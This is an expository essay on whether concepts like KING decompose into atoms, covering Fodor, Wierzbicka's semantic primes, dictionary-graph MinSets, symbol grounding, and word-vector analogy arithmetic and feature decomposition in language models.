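One of Quine's arguments is that we test our beliefs in groups. Opponents of Copernicus said that if the Earth moved around the Sun, the stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them shift. This objection assumed that the stars were fairly close. Astronomers rightly gave up that assumption instead of the idea that the Earth moves. Quine thought that, in principle, we could give up any sentence if enough of our other beliefs changed. For example, people once thought that being the shortest distance between two points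 was part of the meaning of "straight line", but modern physics gave them reasons to reconsider.

"Every king is male" is another example. In 1384 the Poles crowned Jadwiga, a girl of about ten, as king. We could say that the sentence turned out to be false, or that the Poles were using "king" in a slightly different sense, as the name of an office. It is hard to see what fact about the meaning of "king" would settle which is right.

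Laurence and Margolis think Quine's argument rules out less than many philosophers suppose. He was mainly attacking the claim that some truths are immune to any evidence. A sentence can still be true because of its meaning, even if we have to find out what it means by ordinary research. If a man says sincerely that he killed his father and that his father is alive, we conclude that he doesn't mean what we do by "killed".

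Even if such inferences are special, they needn't come from a concept's parts. Fodor and colleagues proposed to handle them with meaning postulates, rules that permit a step from one concept to another. One rule would take us from KING to MALE and another from KILLED to DIED. They argued that we need some rules like these anyway, since anything blue is coloured, but BLUE isn't COLOURED plus some further part. Locke had seen the same with RED.

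So MONARCH could be part of KING, or something that anyone who has the concept KING must be ready to infer from it, or something that most people who have the concept merely happen to infer.

| | Part | Required inference | Optional inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can someone have KING but not MONARCH? | no | no | yes |
| Does every thought about a king contain MONARCH? | yes | no | no |
| Can the connections run in a circle? | no | yes | yes |

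Evidence that people infer MONARCH from KING is not enough to show which column is right. Testing a definition by asking people whether they agree with it provides only this kind of evidence.

Pitt thinks meaning postulates are a poor substitute for parts. They treat the step from "blue" to "coloured" just like the step from "has two parents" to "has fewer than six parents", although only the first seems to depend on the meaning of a word. They also make it a brute fact that "father" means the same as "male parent" and that "male father" is redundant, whereas parts explain both facts in the same way. We can add that postulates require separate rules to get from "king", "prince", "uncle" and "bull" to "male", while a single marker covers all four.

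This is the best argument for decomposition in the dispute, though it would be stronger if there were more cases like "father". Pitt allows for other cases by denying that a concept's parts always combine with "and" or always add up to a definition. A polygon is a closed rectilinear plane figure, but it is a kind of plane figure and not a kind of rectilinear thing, so PLANE FIGURE is more central to the concept. He also allows that colour words may have structure even though nobody can define them. This weakens the argument from BLUE, but it also makes his theory harder to test, because failing to find a definition no longer counts against it.

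### Robins, penguins and pet fish

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people consider robins better examples of birds than penguins, and that they agree surprisingly closely on such judgments. They are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is. A checklist of necessary conditions for being a bird doesn't predict these differences, since robins and penguins both meet all the conditions.

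One popular explanation is that a concept is a prototype, a list of features that count to different degrees. BIRD would include FLIES, SINGS, HAS FEATHERS and LAYS EGGS. A robin has all of these features, and a penguin has only some but still enough to be a bird. Concepts would still have parts, and a part such as FLIES might have parts of its own, so the analysis could still end in atoms. The theory changes the rule for combining parts from requiring all of them to requiring enough of them.

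But people also find some examples better than others when they know an exact definition. In 1983 Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rate 3 a better example of an odd number than 447, even though they know that a whole number is either odd or not. Typicality therefore doesn't show that a concept lacks a definition. It may reflect how quickly examples come to mind more than what the concept consists of.

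Fodor's main objection to prototypes was that they don't combine. A typical pet is a dog or a cat, and a typical fish is something like a trout. A typical pet fish is a goldfish, which is neither a typical pet nor a typical fish. So we can't work out the prototype of PET FISH from the prototypes of PET and FISH, even though we can easily work out what "pet fish" means from "pet" and "fish". Many combinations have no prototype. There is no typical pet fish that once belonged to a king of Poland, but everyone understands the description. NOT A CAT has no prototype either, since a bagel is no more typical of things that aren't cats than the number nine is.

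Defenders of prototypes can reply that we adjust them using what we know about the world. We may well arrive at the goldfish as the prototype of "pet fish" because we know that people keep small, colourful fish in bowls. But someone who had never seen an aquarium, and so lacked that knowledge, would also understand "pet fish".

A better response is that perhaps we use prototypes only to recognise things quickly, and the concept itself is something else that does combine with other concepts. Khalidi takes a similar view, associating prototypes mainly with automatic processing rather than deliberate reasoning. This fits both the goldfish and the odd-number examples. It also means that Rosch's findings don't show whether the concept itself has parts.

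### KING as a leaf

In *Concepts* (1998), Fodor argued that definitions, prototypes and theories based on systems of belief all make the same mistake of identifying a concept by its connections with other concepts. Stainton and Viger (2000), in *Review of Concepts*, quote his alternative principle that having one concept never requires having any other.

The principle applies to concepts that single words express. Fodor agreed that MALE MONARCH has MALE and MONARCH as parts, and that we understand new phrases by understanding their words. But he held that KING has no parts, which makes it a compositional leaf. KING and MALE MONARCH would then be different concepts even if they applied to the same people. His view would require tens of thousands of atoms for English alone, whereas Anna Wierzbicka would look for a few dozen.

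Fodor holds that KING gets its content from a lawlike link between the concept and the property of being a king. Roughly, KING is about kings because kings cause people to think KING.

But actors in cardboard crowns also cause people to think KING, and the concept isn't about actors. Fodor answered that actors have this effect only because kings do. If kings stopped making us think KING, actors dressed as kings would stop too, but we could learn to see through every costume and still think KING when we met a king. In his theory, a concept is about the things that its other causes depend on in this way.

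Critics doubt that a link to the world is enough for meaning. *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* defends the view, which it traces to Wittgenstein and Quine, that meaning depends on how whole systems of representations relate to one another and to the world. In Wittgenstein's example, if we point at a chess king and say "this is the king", a person learns how to use the piece only if they already know most of the rules of chess.

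Fodor could reply that this concerns how we teach someone a concept, and that once they have it, its content comes from its link to chess kings. He could also say that the rules people know may vary from person to person. Even so, his principle requires that someone could have the concept of a chess king without any concept of a game, a move or a piece, and there is something odd about such a person.

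### How to acquire DOORKNOB

Fodor's best-known conclusion followed from an argument about learning. It applies to KING as follows:

1. To learn a concept is to form a hypothesis about which things it applies to and to test the hypothesis on examples.
2. Somebody who learns that KING applies to male monarchs must already have MALE and MONARCH in order to form that hypothesis.
3. If KING has no parts, no hypothesis in terms of other concepts captures its content. The only correct one is that KING applies to kings, and a learner needs KING to form it.
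4. So nobody can learn KING.

Locke would have accepted the reasoning for RED, but he thought most concepts were complex. Fodor thought almost no concepts expressed by single words were complex, so he argued that nearly all of them, including CARBURETTOR, are innate, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* recounts. He meant that experience triggers these concepts without teaching them, not that babies think about carburettors.

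Some evidence from children counts against this. Stringer (2012) reports an experiment with children as young as two years and ten months, and argues from their accurate grammar that they acquire concepts piece by piece, and therefore that the concepts have pieces. But a child who gradually learns more about what follows from KING might be adding inferences to an atomic concept, so the evidence would need to rule out the possibilities in the second and third columns of the table above.

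Fodor came to see a difficulty in his own view that experience triggers concepts. We get the concept DOORKNOB from experience with doorknobs. If we learned it by testing hypotheses, this would be easy to explain, because doorknobs would be our evidence. But if experience merely triggers the concept, then any experience could have given it to us, even a bang on the head or the sight of giraffes.

Fodor's answer in 1998 was about what doorknobs are rather than how minds work. Unlike samples of water, doorknobs share no hidden structure. Something is a doorknob because it strikes people, with the kind of minds we have, as belonging with typical doorknobs. So it is unsurprising that we get the concept from typical doorknobs, since the property is defined by the effect they have on us. The concept itself may not have to be innate, only a mind that responds in this way.

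This was a large retreat from the claim that nearly all concepts are innate. It also sharply separated atomic concepts from natural kinds, since the concept DOORKNOB has no parts, yet being a doorknob depends entirely on us. Fodor needed a different account for WATER, because water would be what it is whether or not anyone responded to it. He thought people first pick out water by its familiar appearance and can pick it out by its underlying nature only later, with the help of science.

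The account of doorknobs doesn't explain how the mind gets from a few doorknobs to a lasting concept. It also doesn't fit KING very well. A king in disguise is still a king, even if everyone he meets takes him for a beggar, and a child can acquire KING from stories without meeting anyone who looks like a king.

Laurence and Margolis (2002), in *Radical Concept Nativism*, reject Fodor's nativism and find the earlier replies to it inadequate. They separate what a concept is made of from what keeps it linked to the world, which they call a sustaining mechanism. A child who sees some zebras may notice their shape and stripes, assume that animals with this look share some deeper nature, and set up a new mental symbol for that kind of animal. From then on, zebras usually activate the symbol. The child has learned ZEBRA, although the concept has neither STRIPED nor any other concept as a part.

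The child uses other concepts, or at least other representations, to keep the link in place, but no particular one is necessary. Someone who has never seen a zebra may know them from a book, and someone else may rely on a zookeeper to tell zebras from painted donkeys. For KING, the mechanism might be a willingness to defer to historians and heralds. So step 3 of Fodor's argument can be true while step 4 is false, because setting up a new symbol and linking it to a kind is a way of learning other than testing a definition.

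This seems to be the right answer to the argument. It shows that an atomic concept need not be innate, though not that ZEBRA or KING is atomic. It requires children to have some abilities from the start, such as noticing shapes and expecting things that look alike to share a nature. In their 1999 survey, Laurence and Margolis had already proposed that concepts are atoms connected to several kinds of structure, including prototypes and beliefs. On that proposal, a person can use MONARCH to explain what a king is and a crown to recognise one, and neither has to be part of KING.

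## The smallest vocabulary that can define the rest, from 1972

The Polish linguist Anna Wierzbicka thinks that about 65 atomic concepts are enough for every language, whereas Fodor needed tens of thousands. In *Semantic Primitives* (1972), she took up Leibniz's plan of replacing words with their definitions until only indefinable ones remained. Linguists now call her approach the Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM) and its indefinable meanings semantic primes.

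### Two tests for a prime

A prime must be impossible to paraphrase in simpler terms, and every language must have a way to express it. Griffith University's *Natural Semantic Metalanguage (NSM)* allows "words or other linguistic expressions", so the expression can be a verb ending or a set phrase instead of a separate word.

Cliff Goddard, Wierzbicka's main collaborator, argues that an irreducible core must remain after linguists have decomposed every expression they can. His argument requires each definition to use only words simpler than the one it defines. No chain of definitions can then return to its starting point, because nothing is simpler than itself, and every chain must stop, because a language has finitely many words. This rules out circular definitions, which Locke's argument did not. But it assumes that words have an order of simplicity that doesn't depend on which definitions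 we choose.

The list of primes includes I, YOU, SOMEONE, PEOPLE, THIS, GOOD, BAD, THINK, WANT, SEE, SAY, DO, HAPPEN, NOT and BECAUSE. Moore also thought that GOOD couldn't be defined. MALE, MONARCH, DOG and RED aren't on the list. RED fails the test of universality, however simple it seems to an English speaker. Baartmans, Raffel and colleagues note in *Towards Universal Semantics with Large Language Models* (2025) that some languages have no words for "green" and "blue", and that Warlpiri, an Aboriginal language of Australia, has no dedicated colour terms at all.

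Wierzbicka began with 14 primes. They included WORLD, IMAGINE and BECOME, which she later dropped, but not GOOD, which she later added. In 2002, linguists working on six languages, including Malay, Mandarin and Lao, claimed to find between 56 and 60 primes in each. The list has since grown to about 65, and proponents say they have found the primes in more than 90 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages.

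The growth of the list is not an objection, since a linguist may fail to paraphrase a word she had expected to be easy. But she can also miss a paraphrase that exists, which is why IMAGINE and BECOME were later removed. The first test therefore has the same weakness as Moore's open question. Some pairs on the current list also look suspicious. BEFORE and AFTER are both primes, but "A happened before B" is true exactly when "B happened after A" is. Either word could define the other, and neither is obviously simpler.

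### Killing, in primes

Linguists in this tradition call a paraphrase into primes an explication. Their explication of "someone X killed someone Y" has four lines:

| Line | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| someone X did something to someone else Y | X has to act on Y |
| because of this, something happened to Y at the same time | the act has an immediate effect on Y |
| because of this, something happened to Y's body | the effect is physical |
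| because of this, after this Y was not living anymore | Y may die later |

This definition of "kill" is better than "X caused Y to die". A man who hires an assassin on Saturday causes a death on Sunday, but nothing happens to the victim on Saturday, so the hirer hasn't killed him. That fits Fodor's argument about the timing of killing and melting.

The definition still doesn't fit "kill" exactly. "Someone else" excludes people who kill themselves. And if X breaks Y's leg, and Y dies when the ambulance crashes on the way to hospital, all four lines seem to be true, but few of us would say that X killed Y. A defender could reply that Y didn't die *because* of the broken leg in the relevant sense, but BECAUSE is a prime, so nobody can define that sense.

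KING takes more work. We could begin like this:

- this someone is a man
- many people live in one place
- these people think like this: "this man is above all other people here; if he says 'I want you to do this', we can't not do it"

MAN is a semantic molecule rather than a prime. Explications may also contain molecules, which are more complex words that linguists have ideally already explicated. The other lines avoid "royal" and "kingdom", so the definition isn't circular, as the dictionaries' definitions were. But ABOVE is on the list as a word for position in space, and using it for rank needs a further explanation. The sketch also fits a dictator. To exclude him, we would have to mention oaths, crowns or the dead king's sons, each of which needs its own explication.

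### Whether SAY and WANT are universal

Critics have also questioned whether the same primes exist in different languages. *Suppletion, lexical meaning, semantic primitives, and translation data* compares the words for SAY in English, Hebrew, Japanese and Spanish and finds that they very often don't translate each other. Goddard and Wierzbicka have had a similar dispute with Olesya Khanina over WANT, and she answered them in *Reply to Goddard and Wierzbicka*.

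The usual defence is that a word can have several senses and only one of them has to be the prime. For example, Spanish speakers use "querer" both for wanting a coffee and for loving a person. Goddard (2000), in *Polysemy*, defends the traditional method, which gives a word two senses if no single paraphrase fits all its uses. This works for the loving sense of "querer", which we can paraphrase and set aside. But if WANT is a prime, nobody can paraphrase the wanting sense. We can only give sample sentences, such as "I want to do this", and say that the prime is what "want" means in them. If a sample translates badly, a linguist can assign it to another sense. That may be correct in each case, but it makes the test of universality very hard to fail.

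In *Colour word trouble*, Saunders and van Brakel (1999) argue that choosing primes such as SEE repeats, at a higher level, the fallacies they had criticised in the science of colour words. If RED isn't universal, we shouldn't assume that SEE is just because English speakers find it basic.

Goddard (1998), in *Bad arguments against semantic primitives*, rejects some less serious objections, which assume that a theory of primes must include implausible claims about how children learn words or how listeners process them. Rejecting them seems fair, since even Kintsch's experiment on "convince" and "believe" didn't refute decomposition.

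The number of primes is also disputed. Yorick Wilks's program for analysing sentences, published in 1975, used 70 primitives. *Designing Statistical Language Learners*, a thesis about noun compounds, accepts that a finite set could represent meaning but argues that it would need thousands of elements.

### Letting language models write the explications

An expert can spend weeks or months on one explication. Baartmans and colleagues used language models to write explications of 149 English words, then had three models score them, including Llama-3.1-8B, which had written some of them. For each word, the scoring models predicted the word hidden in an ambiguous passage, first without the explication and then with it. Scores went up to 40, and an explication scored well if it made the right word much more probable. It lost points if it contained lines that could be deleted without loss, or if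 the scoring models still relied on clues elsewhere in the passage.

They also trained a model of their own, DeepNSM, on explications that had done well on this kind of test. Some of the results were as follows:

| Source | Score | Share of words that are primes | Share that contain the word itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary definitions | 12.14 | 8.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.86 | 43.9% | 2.0% |
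| DeepNSM-8B | 7.34 | 63.9% | 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 6.95 | 59.9% | 1.3% |

Dictionary definitions, which hardly use primes, scored highest by a wide margin. Baartmans and colleagues call this misleading, because a definition that contains the word it defines gives the answer away. But only a tenth of the definitions did that, and even if all of those had scored the full 40, the rest would have averaged about 9, still higher than any model's score. It seems more likely that specific words identify a meaning better. "Unmarried man" is enough to identify "bachelor", which is much harder to do with words like "someone" and "do".

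This is weak evidence against Wierzbicka, because an expert's explications might be far better than GPT-4o's. For example, GPT-4o's explication of "rough" read more like one of "pointy". The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones might also do better.

Explications did survive translation better than dictionary definitions. Baartmans and colleagues used Google Translate to put both into Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, and back into English, then scored from 0 to 100 how much of the original wording remained. Dictionary definitions scored 35.1, and the best explications scored 56.9. Explications from the smallest Llama model scored 45.0 even though only 29% of their words were primes, so a good part of the advantage may come from plain wording in general rather than from the primes.

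Two papers from July 2026 apply explications to emotions. In *Faithful by Definition*, Xing and Cambria (2026) have a language model rewrite a description of an event as a short script in NSM vocabulary. Fixed rules, taken from published definitions, then name the emotion from the script alone. The system was right 33% of the time on a small test set, not significantly different from the accuracy of a conventional classifier. Xing and Cambria attribute all the risk of error to the rewriting, but the published definitions could also be wrong, in which case the rules would name the wrong emotion even from a perfect script.

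Experiments on four small models in *Semantic Primes as Explanans for Emotion in Large Language Models* suggest that the models treat an explication written in semantic primes as interchangeable with the emotion it describes. The experimenters could also recover the primes from the models' internal states. This doesn't show that the primes are atomic for the models, since researchers can recover emotions from those states too.

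### Cutting every loop in a dictionary

Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues (2014), in *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries*, count the leaves without deciding which words are simpler. They treat a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word to every word whose definition uses it. They leave out function words such as "if" and "is", keep only the first meaning of each word, and ignore word order. Then they proceed in three steps:

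1. Remove every word that no definition uses. This may leave other words with nothing to define, so repeat until every remaining word helps to define something. They call what remains the Kernel.
2. Find the loops in the Kernel. A loop is a series of words in which each helps to define the next and the last helps to define the first.
3. Find the smallest set of words that includes at least one word from every loop. They call this a MinSet.

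Somebody who knows the words in a MinSet can learn all the others by looking them up in the right order. Suppose some words could never be learned this way. Each of them would have another such word in its definition, which would have another in its own definition, and so on. Because the dictionary is finite, this chain would eventually repeat a word and form a loop of unknown words. But the MinSet contains a word from every loop, so at least one word in the loop would already be known.

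Consider a dictionary of six words:

| Word | Definition |
|---|---|
| king | male monarch |
| queen | female monarch |
| monarch | one who is over a kingdom |
| kingdom | all that is under a king |
| male | not female |
| female | not male |

No definition uses "queen", so we remove it. The other five words form two loops. "Male" and "female" define each other, and "king" leads to "kingdom", "kingdom" to "monarch", and "monarch" back to "king". We need one word from each loop, so a MinSet has two words.

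Suppose Ann already knows "king" and "male". She can look up "kingdom", then "monarch", then "female", then "queen". Ben knows "monarch" and "female" instead. He can look up "male", then "king", then "kingdom", and he can look up "queen" at any point. Both can learn the whole dictionary, but "king" is a leaf for Ann and a compound for Ben. Four other pairs would also work.

The dictionary determines how many leaves we need but not which words they are. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues compare this to choosing axes for a space. A flat surface always needs two axes, but we can draw them in many directions. So in a closed dictionary, we choose the leaves rather than discover them. Wierzbicka would avoid the choice by rejecting some definitions. If MONARCH is simpler than KING, for instance, she would not allow a definition of "monarch" that depends on "king", even indirectly through "kingdom".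 But nothing in the graph shows that MONARCH is simpler.

### Four real dictionaries

The same method gives these results for full-sized dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Words | Kernel | MinSet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 (8.9%) | 373 (1.5%) |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 (7.5%) | 452 (1.5%) |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 (12.0%) | 1,396 (1.5%) |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 (11.5%) | 1,094 (1.3%) |

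Nobody knows a quick way to find a MinSet in every graph. For the two larger dictionaries, several days of computing produced sets close to the minimum size, but possibly not at it. The editors of the Cambridge and Longman dictionaries had meant to define everything with 2,000 common words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues found that the editors hadn't kept to that limit, but that a few hundred well-chosen words would have been enough.

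Most of the Kernel belongs to one large group, the Core, in which a chain of definitions leads from any word to any other. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), an earlier study of the same kind, points out that the Core can't define the rest of the dictionary, because there are smaller loops of definitions outside it. Someone who knew every word in the Core still couldn't learn the words in those loops from their definitions. Likewise, knowing "male" and "female" isn't enough to understand the definition of "king" without also knowing "monarch".

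These figures are hard to compare with Wierzbicka's 65. Her list includes words like NOT and BECAUSE, which the graphs leave out, so the difference in content words is greater than it looks. But she wants a paraphrase to capture a word's whole meaning, while a dictionary definition only has to help a reader. A dictionary might define "apple" as "round red fruit", which also fits a cherry. The graphs also ignore word order, so they represent "child of a king" and "king who is a child" the same way, as Leibniz's products did.

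The results also depend on how the editors happened to word their definitions. If our small dictionary defined "monarch" as "king or queen", then "queen" would be in the Kernel. A child who knows "queen" and "female" may well work out what a monarch is by ignoring the part about being female, but the method doesn't count this as learning from a definition.

### Learning some words from the world

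Stevan Harnad, who co-wrote the 2014 study, named the symbol grounding problem in 1990. He imagined someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in Chinese. She could look up words forever without finding out what any of them meant. She has to connect at least some words to things without the dictionary, and Harnad calls this grounding.

His account of grounding relies on learning to sort things. For example, someone who picks mushrooms gradually learns to tell them from toadstools by finding out which ones make her ill. Once she has grounded enough words, definitions can spare her much of this trial and error. If she knows "striped", "grey" and "mushroom", a friend can tell her that the striped grey mushrooms are poisonous.

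Grounding is supposed to settle the choice of leaves, because a person's leaves are the words she learned from experience. If Ann learned "king" from pictures and Ben learned it from a dictionary, they differ in a way the graph doesn't show. Grounding also excludes some choices the graph allows. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues invent a "peekaboo-unicorn", a horse with one horn that vanishes whenever anyone tries to observe it. We understand the definition, but nobody could have learned the word by looking at examples.

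But grounding doesn't give everyone the same set of leaves. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues see no reason to expect different people to have the same grounding words, though they expect a lot of overlap because people have many experiences in common. They also think most people keep learning from both experience and definitions throughout their lives, so somebody may have grounded "king", "monarch" and "male" even though two words would have been enough. And as with Locke's ideas of animals, learning KING from examples doesn't show that the concept has no parts.

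The dictionary evidence only partly fits the theory. People learn Core words earlier than other words and use them more often, as we would expect if they were the foundation for the rest. But Core words are about as concrete as words outside the Kernel, and we would expect them to be especially concrete if people learned the foundation through their senses. The Kernel words outside the Core are more concrete, but people learn them later than Core words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues find part of this pattern puzzling, and all of the differences are fairly small.

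Harnad's approach also leads to very different basic words from Wierzbicka's. RED and APPLE are good candidates for grounding because a teacher can point to examples, but neither is one of Wierzbicka's primes. Her primes include NOT and BECAUSE, which a teacher can't point to. The graphs avoid this problem by leaving out function words, so they don't show how a learner comes to understand these words, which definitions depend on.

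A language model trained only on text is in some ways like the person with the Chinese dictionary, though it learns from far more than definitions. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) holds that language must first be grounded in sensory input, and that people attach good or bad feelings even to abstract words such as "democracy". Others disagree that grounding is necessary. *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* (Søgaard, 2025) distinguishes five positions on whether language models understand meaning, which differ partly over whether meaning consists in inferences or in reference to things. If inferences are enough, a model could have meanings without any grounded words, and perception would play no part in choosing its leaves.

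## From word vectors to dictionaries of features, 2013 to 2023

A program that learns only from text can only use which words occur near each other. In 2013, researchers at Google showed how much a program can learn this way, and others built on their work over the next ten years. The models from this period were tiny by current standards, but researchers still use many of the methods and terms.

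### Learning words from their neighbours

Many language programs of the time stored each word as an entry in a list, so "king" was no more similar to "queen" than to "cabbage". According to Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, such programs treated words as atomic units. Mikolov and his colleagues gave each word a vector instead, usually with several hundred numbers. One of their two methods, Skip-gram, works roughly as follows:

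1. Give every word a vector of random numbers.
2. Take a word from the text and use its vector to predict the words around it, up to ten places away on either side.
3. Adjust the numbers slightly, so that the words that really occur there become more probable.
4. Repeat this for billions of words.

The other method, CBOW, averages the vectors of the four words before a gap and the four words after it, and predicts the missing word from the average.

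"King" and "queen" both appear near "throne" and "crown", so similar vectors for the two words predict their neighbouring words well. Nobody supplies the facts that kings are male or that they reign.

### King minus man plus woman

Suppose each vector has only two numbers. The first is higher for words that often occur near "he", and the second is higher for words that often occur near "throne". The values here are invented:

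| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| man | 3 | 0 |
| woman | 1 | 0 |
| king | 3 | 4 |
| queen | 1 | 4 |

We calculate king − man + woman one column at a time. The first column gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1 and the second gives 4 − 0 + 0 = 4, so the result is (1, 4), the vector for "queen". The step from "man" to "woman", which researchers call an offset, subtracts 2 from the first number, and the same step leads from "king" to "queen".

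With real vectors the sum almost never lands exactly on a word, so the program picks the word whose vector points in the most similar direction. The example comes from an earlier 2013 paper by Tomas Mikolov, Wen-tau Yih and Geoffrey Zweig. To test how general the pattern was, Mikolov and colleagues wrote 8,869 questions about meaning, such as "Athens is to Greece as Oslo is to what?", and 10,675 about grammar, such as plurals and past tenses. An answer counted as correct only if it was the exact word expected.

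The best Skip-gram vectors, which had 1,000 numbers per word and were trained on 6 billion words of news, got 65.6% of the questions right, compared with 24.6% for vectors from an older kind of network. Accuracy rose by about ten percentage points when the program averaged the offsets of ten example pairs instead of using one. We would expect this if the pairs share an offset but each also has its own peculiarities. Some of the mistakes were partly reasonable. For the word that goes with "uranium" as "Cu" goes with "copper", one set of vectors gave "plutonium", which is another radioactive element, instead of the symbol "U".

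### Barring the obvious answer

When the program looks for the nearest word, it excludes the three words in the question. Mikolov and colleagues mentioned this, but many people who repeated the king example did not.

Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, tried the same questions without this restriction. In 93% of cases the nearest word was the one to which the program had added the offset, such as "king" in "man is to woman as king is to what?" Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that when the program could return any word, including those in the question, it gave answers such as "man is to king as woman is to king", and its accuracy on the 2013 test fell from 74% to 21%.

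A small change to the invented numbers shows how this can happen. "Woman" moves closer to "man", to (2, 0), and every word gets a third number for its use in connection with bees and rock bands, which is 2 for "queen" and 0 for the others. The sum is now (2, 4, 0), while "king" is (3, 4, 0) and "queen" is (1, 4, 2). The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. The cosine with the sum is 0.98 for "king" and 0.88 for "queen", so "queen" is the answer only because "king" is excluded.

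The restriction can also make an offset look more meaningful than it is. *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that if we ask what goes with "woman" as "apple" goes with "man", the answer is "apples". The program can't return "apple", so it returns a word close by. Linzen correctly answered 70% of the questions about plurals by ignoring the example pair and returning the nearest neighbour of the remaining word. He still got 45% right when he subtracted the offset instead of adding it.

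Plurals are the extreme case. Across all question types, the full method was right about 60% of the time and the nearest neighbour alone about 24%, so the offsets carry some information. But they are rougher than the king example suggests. *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) concludes that the offsets of different pairs are not similar enough to support the arithmetic. A review, *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), reports that the method does worse when the two words in a pair are less alike.

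### Does "king" contain "man"?

One possible explanation of the arithmetic is that word meanings decompose into simpler ones. *The Mechanism of Additive Composition* (2015) treats "king" as roughly "royal male human" and "woman" as "female human", and assumes that the vector for a phrase is the sum of the vectors for its words. Subtracting "male human" from "royal male human" leaves "royal", and adding "female human" gives "queen".

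*Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the same result without assuming that concepts have parts. Its explanation is that "king" and "woman" together predict nearly the same neighbouring words as "queen" and "man" together. If so, the two pairs of vectors have nearly the same sum, and king − man + woman is close to "queen". The similarity in neighbouring words is a fact about how people write, and someone who thinks that the concept KING has no parts would also expect writers to put "he" and "throne" near "king".

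We can't use the arithmetic to decide between these explanations, because it depends only on differences between word vectors. If we add the same vector to all four, king − man + woman still equals queen. The arithmetic shows how "king" differs from "queen", but not what either consists of.

In logic, MALE, MONARCH and KESS (the invented word for kings and princesses) were equally good atoms for sorting the four titles. Word vectors give a reason to prefer MALE and MONARCH, to the extent that "prince" and "princess" differ by the same offset as "king" and "queen". If the offsets are equal, then king + princess = queen + prince, and the same equation must hold for the four words' scores along any direction. It holds for MALE and for MONARCH, since both sides are 1 in each case. For KESS the left side is 2 and the right side is 0, so no direction can encode it.

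Word vectors don't favour any particular axes. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out that we could stretch and rotate all the word vectors in a network and undo the change in the next step of the calculation. The numbers would be different, but the network would behave exactly as before. We therefore have to find the interesting directions in some other way, for example by subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "woman".

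Adding vectors also ignores word order, as Leibniz's multiplication did. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) note that the meaning of "Air Canada" can't easily be built from "air" and "Canada". They found such phrases in the text and gave each one its own vector, which in effect made AIR CANADA one more atom.

### Atoms of discourse

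A word with several unrelated meanings gets only one vector. "Tie", for example, can mean an article of clothing, a drawn match or an act of fastening. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vector for such a word is roughly a weighted average of the vectors its senses would have had if each had its own spelling. The weights depend on how often people use each sense.

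They tested this by merging random pairs of words, as if replacing every "apple" and every "treaty" with "appletreaty". Then they trained a vector for each invented word and compared it with the predicted average. The cosine similarity between the two was about 0.9 with ten merged pairs, and still above 0.7 when about 90% of the vocabulary had been merged.

It is harder to recover the senses from the average, because we can split a vector into a sum in infinitely many ways, just as 12 is both 5 + 7 and 4 + 8. So Arora and colleagues split the vectors for all words at once, using one shared list of directions:

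**v** = *a*₁**A**₁ + *a*₂**A**₂ + *a*₃**A**₃ + … + error

Here **v** is the vector for a word, the **A**s are the shared directions, and at most five of the weights *a* can be nonzero for any one word. A program searches for the directions and weights that make the errors smallest. This method is called sparse coding, and Arora and colleagues call the directions atoms of discourse.

About 2,000 atoms have to represent the entire vocabulary, so each must be useful for many words. One of the atoms for "tie" is close to "trousers", "blouse" and "waistcoat", another to "scoreline", "goalless" and "equaliser", and a third to "wires" and "cables". The fifth, close to "operatic" and "soprano", is a mistake, and Arora and colleagues say that the last atom or two for a word are often wrong.

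Arora and colleagues settled on 2,000 atoms by running the program several times from different random starting points. The resulting lists overlapped so much that merging two lists gave one of about the same size, which suggests that the atoms aren't accidents of one run. But about a hundred atoms seemed to have no meaning, and they admit that 2,000 are too few to distinguish all the senses in a dictionary.

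These atoms are topics, such as clothing or football, and are nothing like MALE or Wierzbicka's primes. Addition also means something different here. When we write "king" as "royal" plus "male" plus "human", all three apply to every king, so addition means something like "and". When we write "tie" as clothing plus football plus wiring, usually only one applies at a time, so addition means something like "or". We can't tell from the vectors which reading is right, yet how we read the addition partly determines whether a component found this way is an atomic concept.

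### More features than dimensions

A language model's activation vector, unlike a word vector, depends on the surrounding text, so "tie" can give rise to different vectors in an article about fashion and in a match report. Elhage and colleagues divide the linear representation hypothesis into two claims about such vectors. They decompose into features that we can understand independently, and each feature has a direction. As a formula:

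**x** = *a*₁**w**₁ + *a*₂**w**₂ + *a*₃**w**₃ + …

Here **x** is the activation vector, **w**₁ is the direction of the first feature and *a*₁ is its strength in the current text. If MALE has the direction (1, 0) and MONARCH has (0, 1), then strengths of 3 and 4 give the vector (3, 4). The calculation a network uses to detect that a text is about a monarch can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the scaled feature directions are then simply added together.

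Elhage and colleagues note that whether a network satisfies the hypothesis depends on what we take the features to be. A network that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on moves in the board game Othello looked like a counterexample, because directions were a poor guide to which squares held black discs and which held white ones. Neel Nanda and colleagues then found directions for "belongs to the player about to move" and "belongs to the opponent", so the network did fit the hypothesis when these replaced "black" and "white" as the features.

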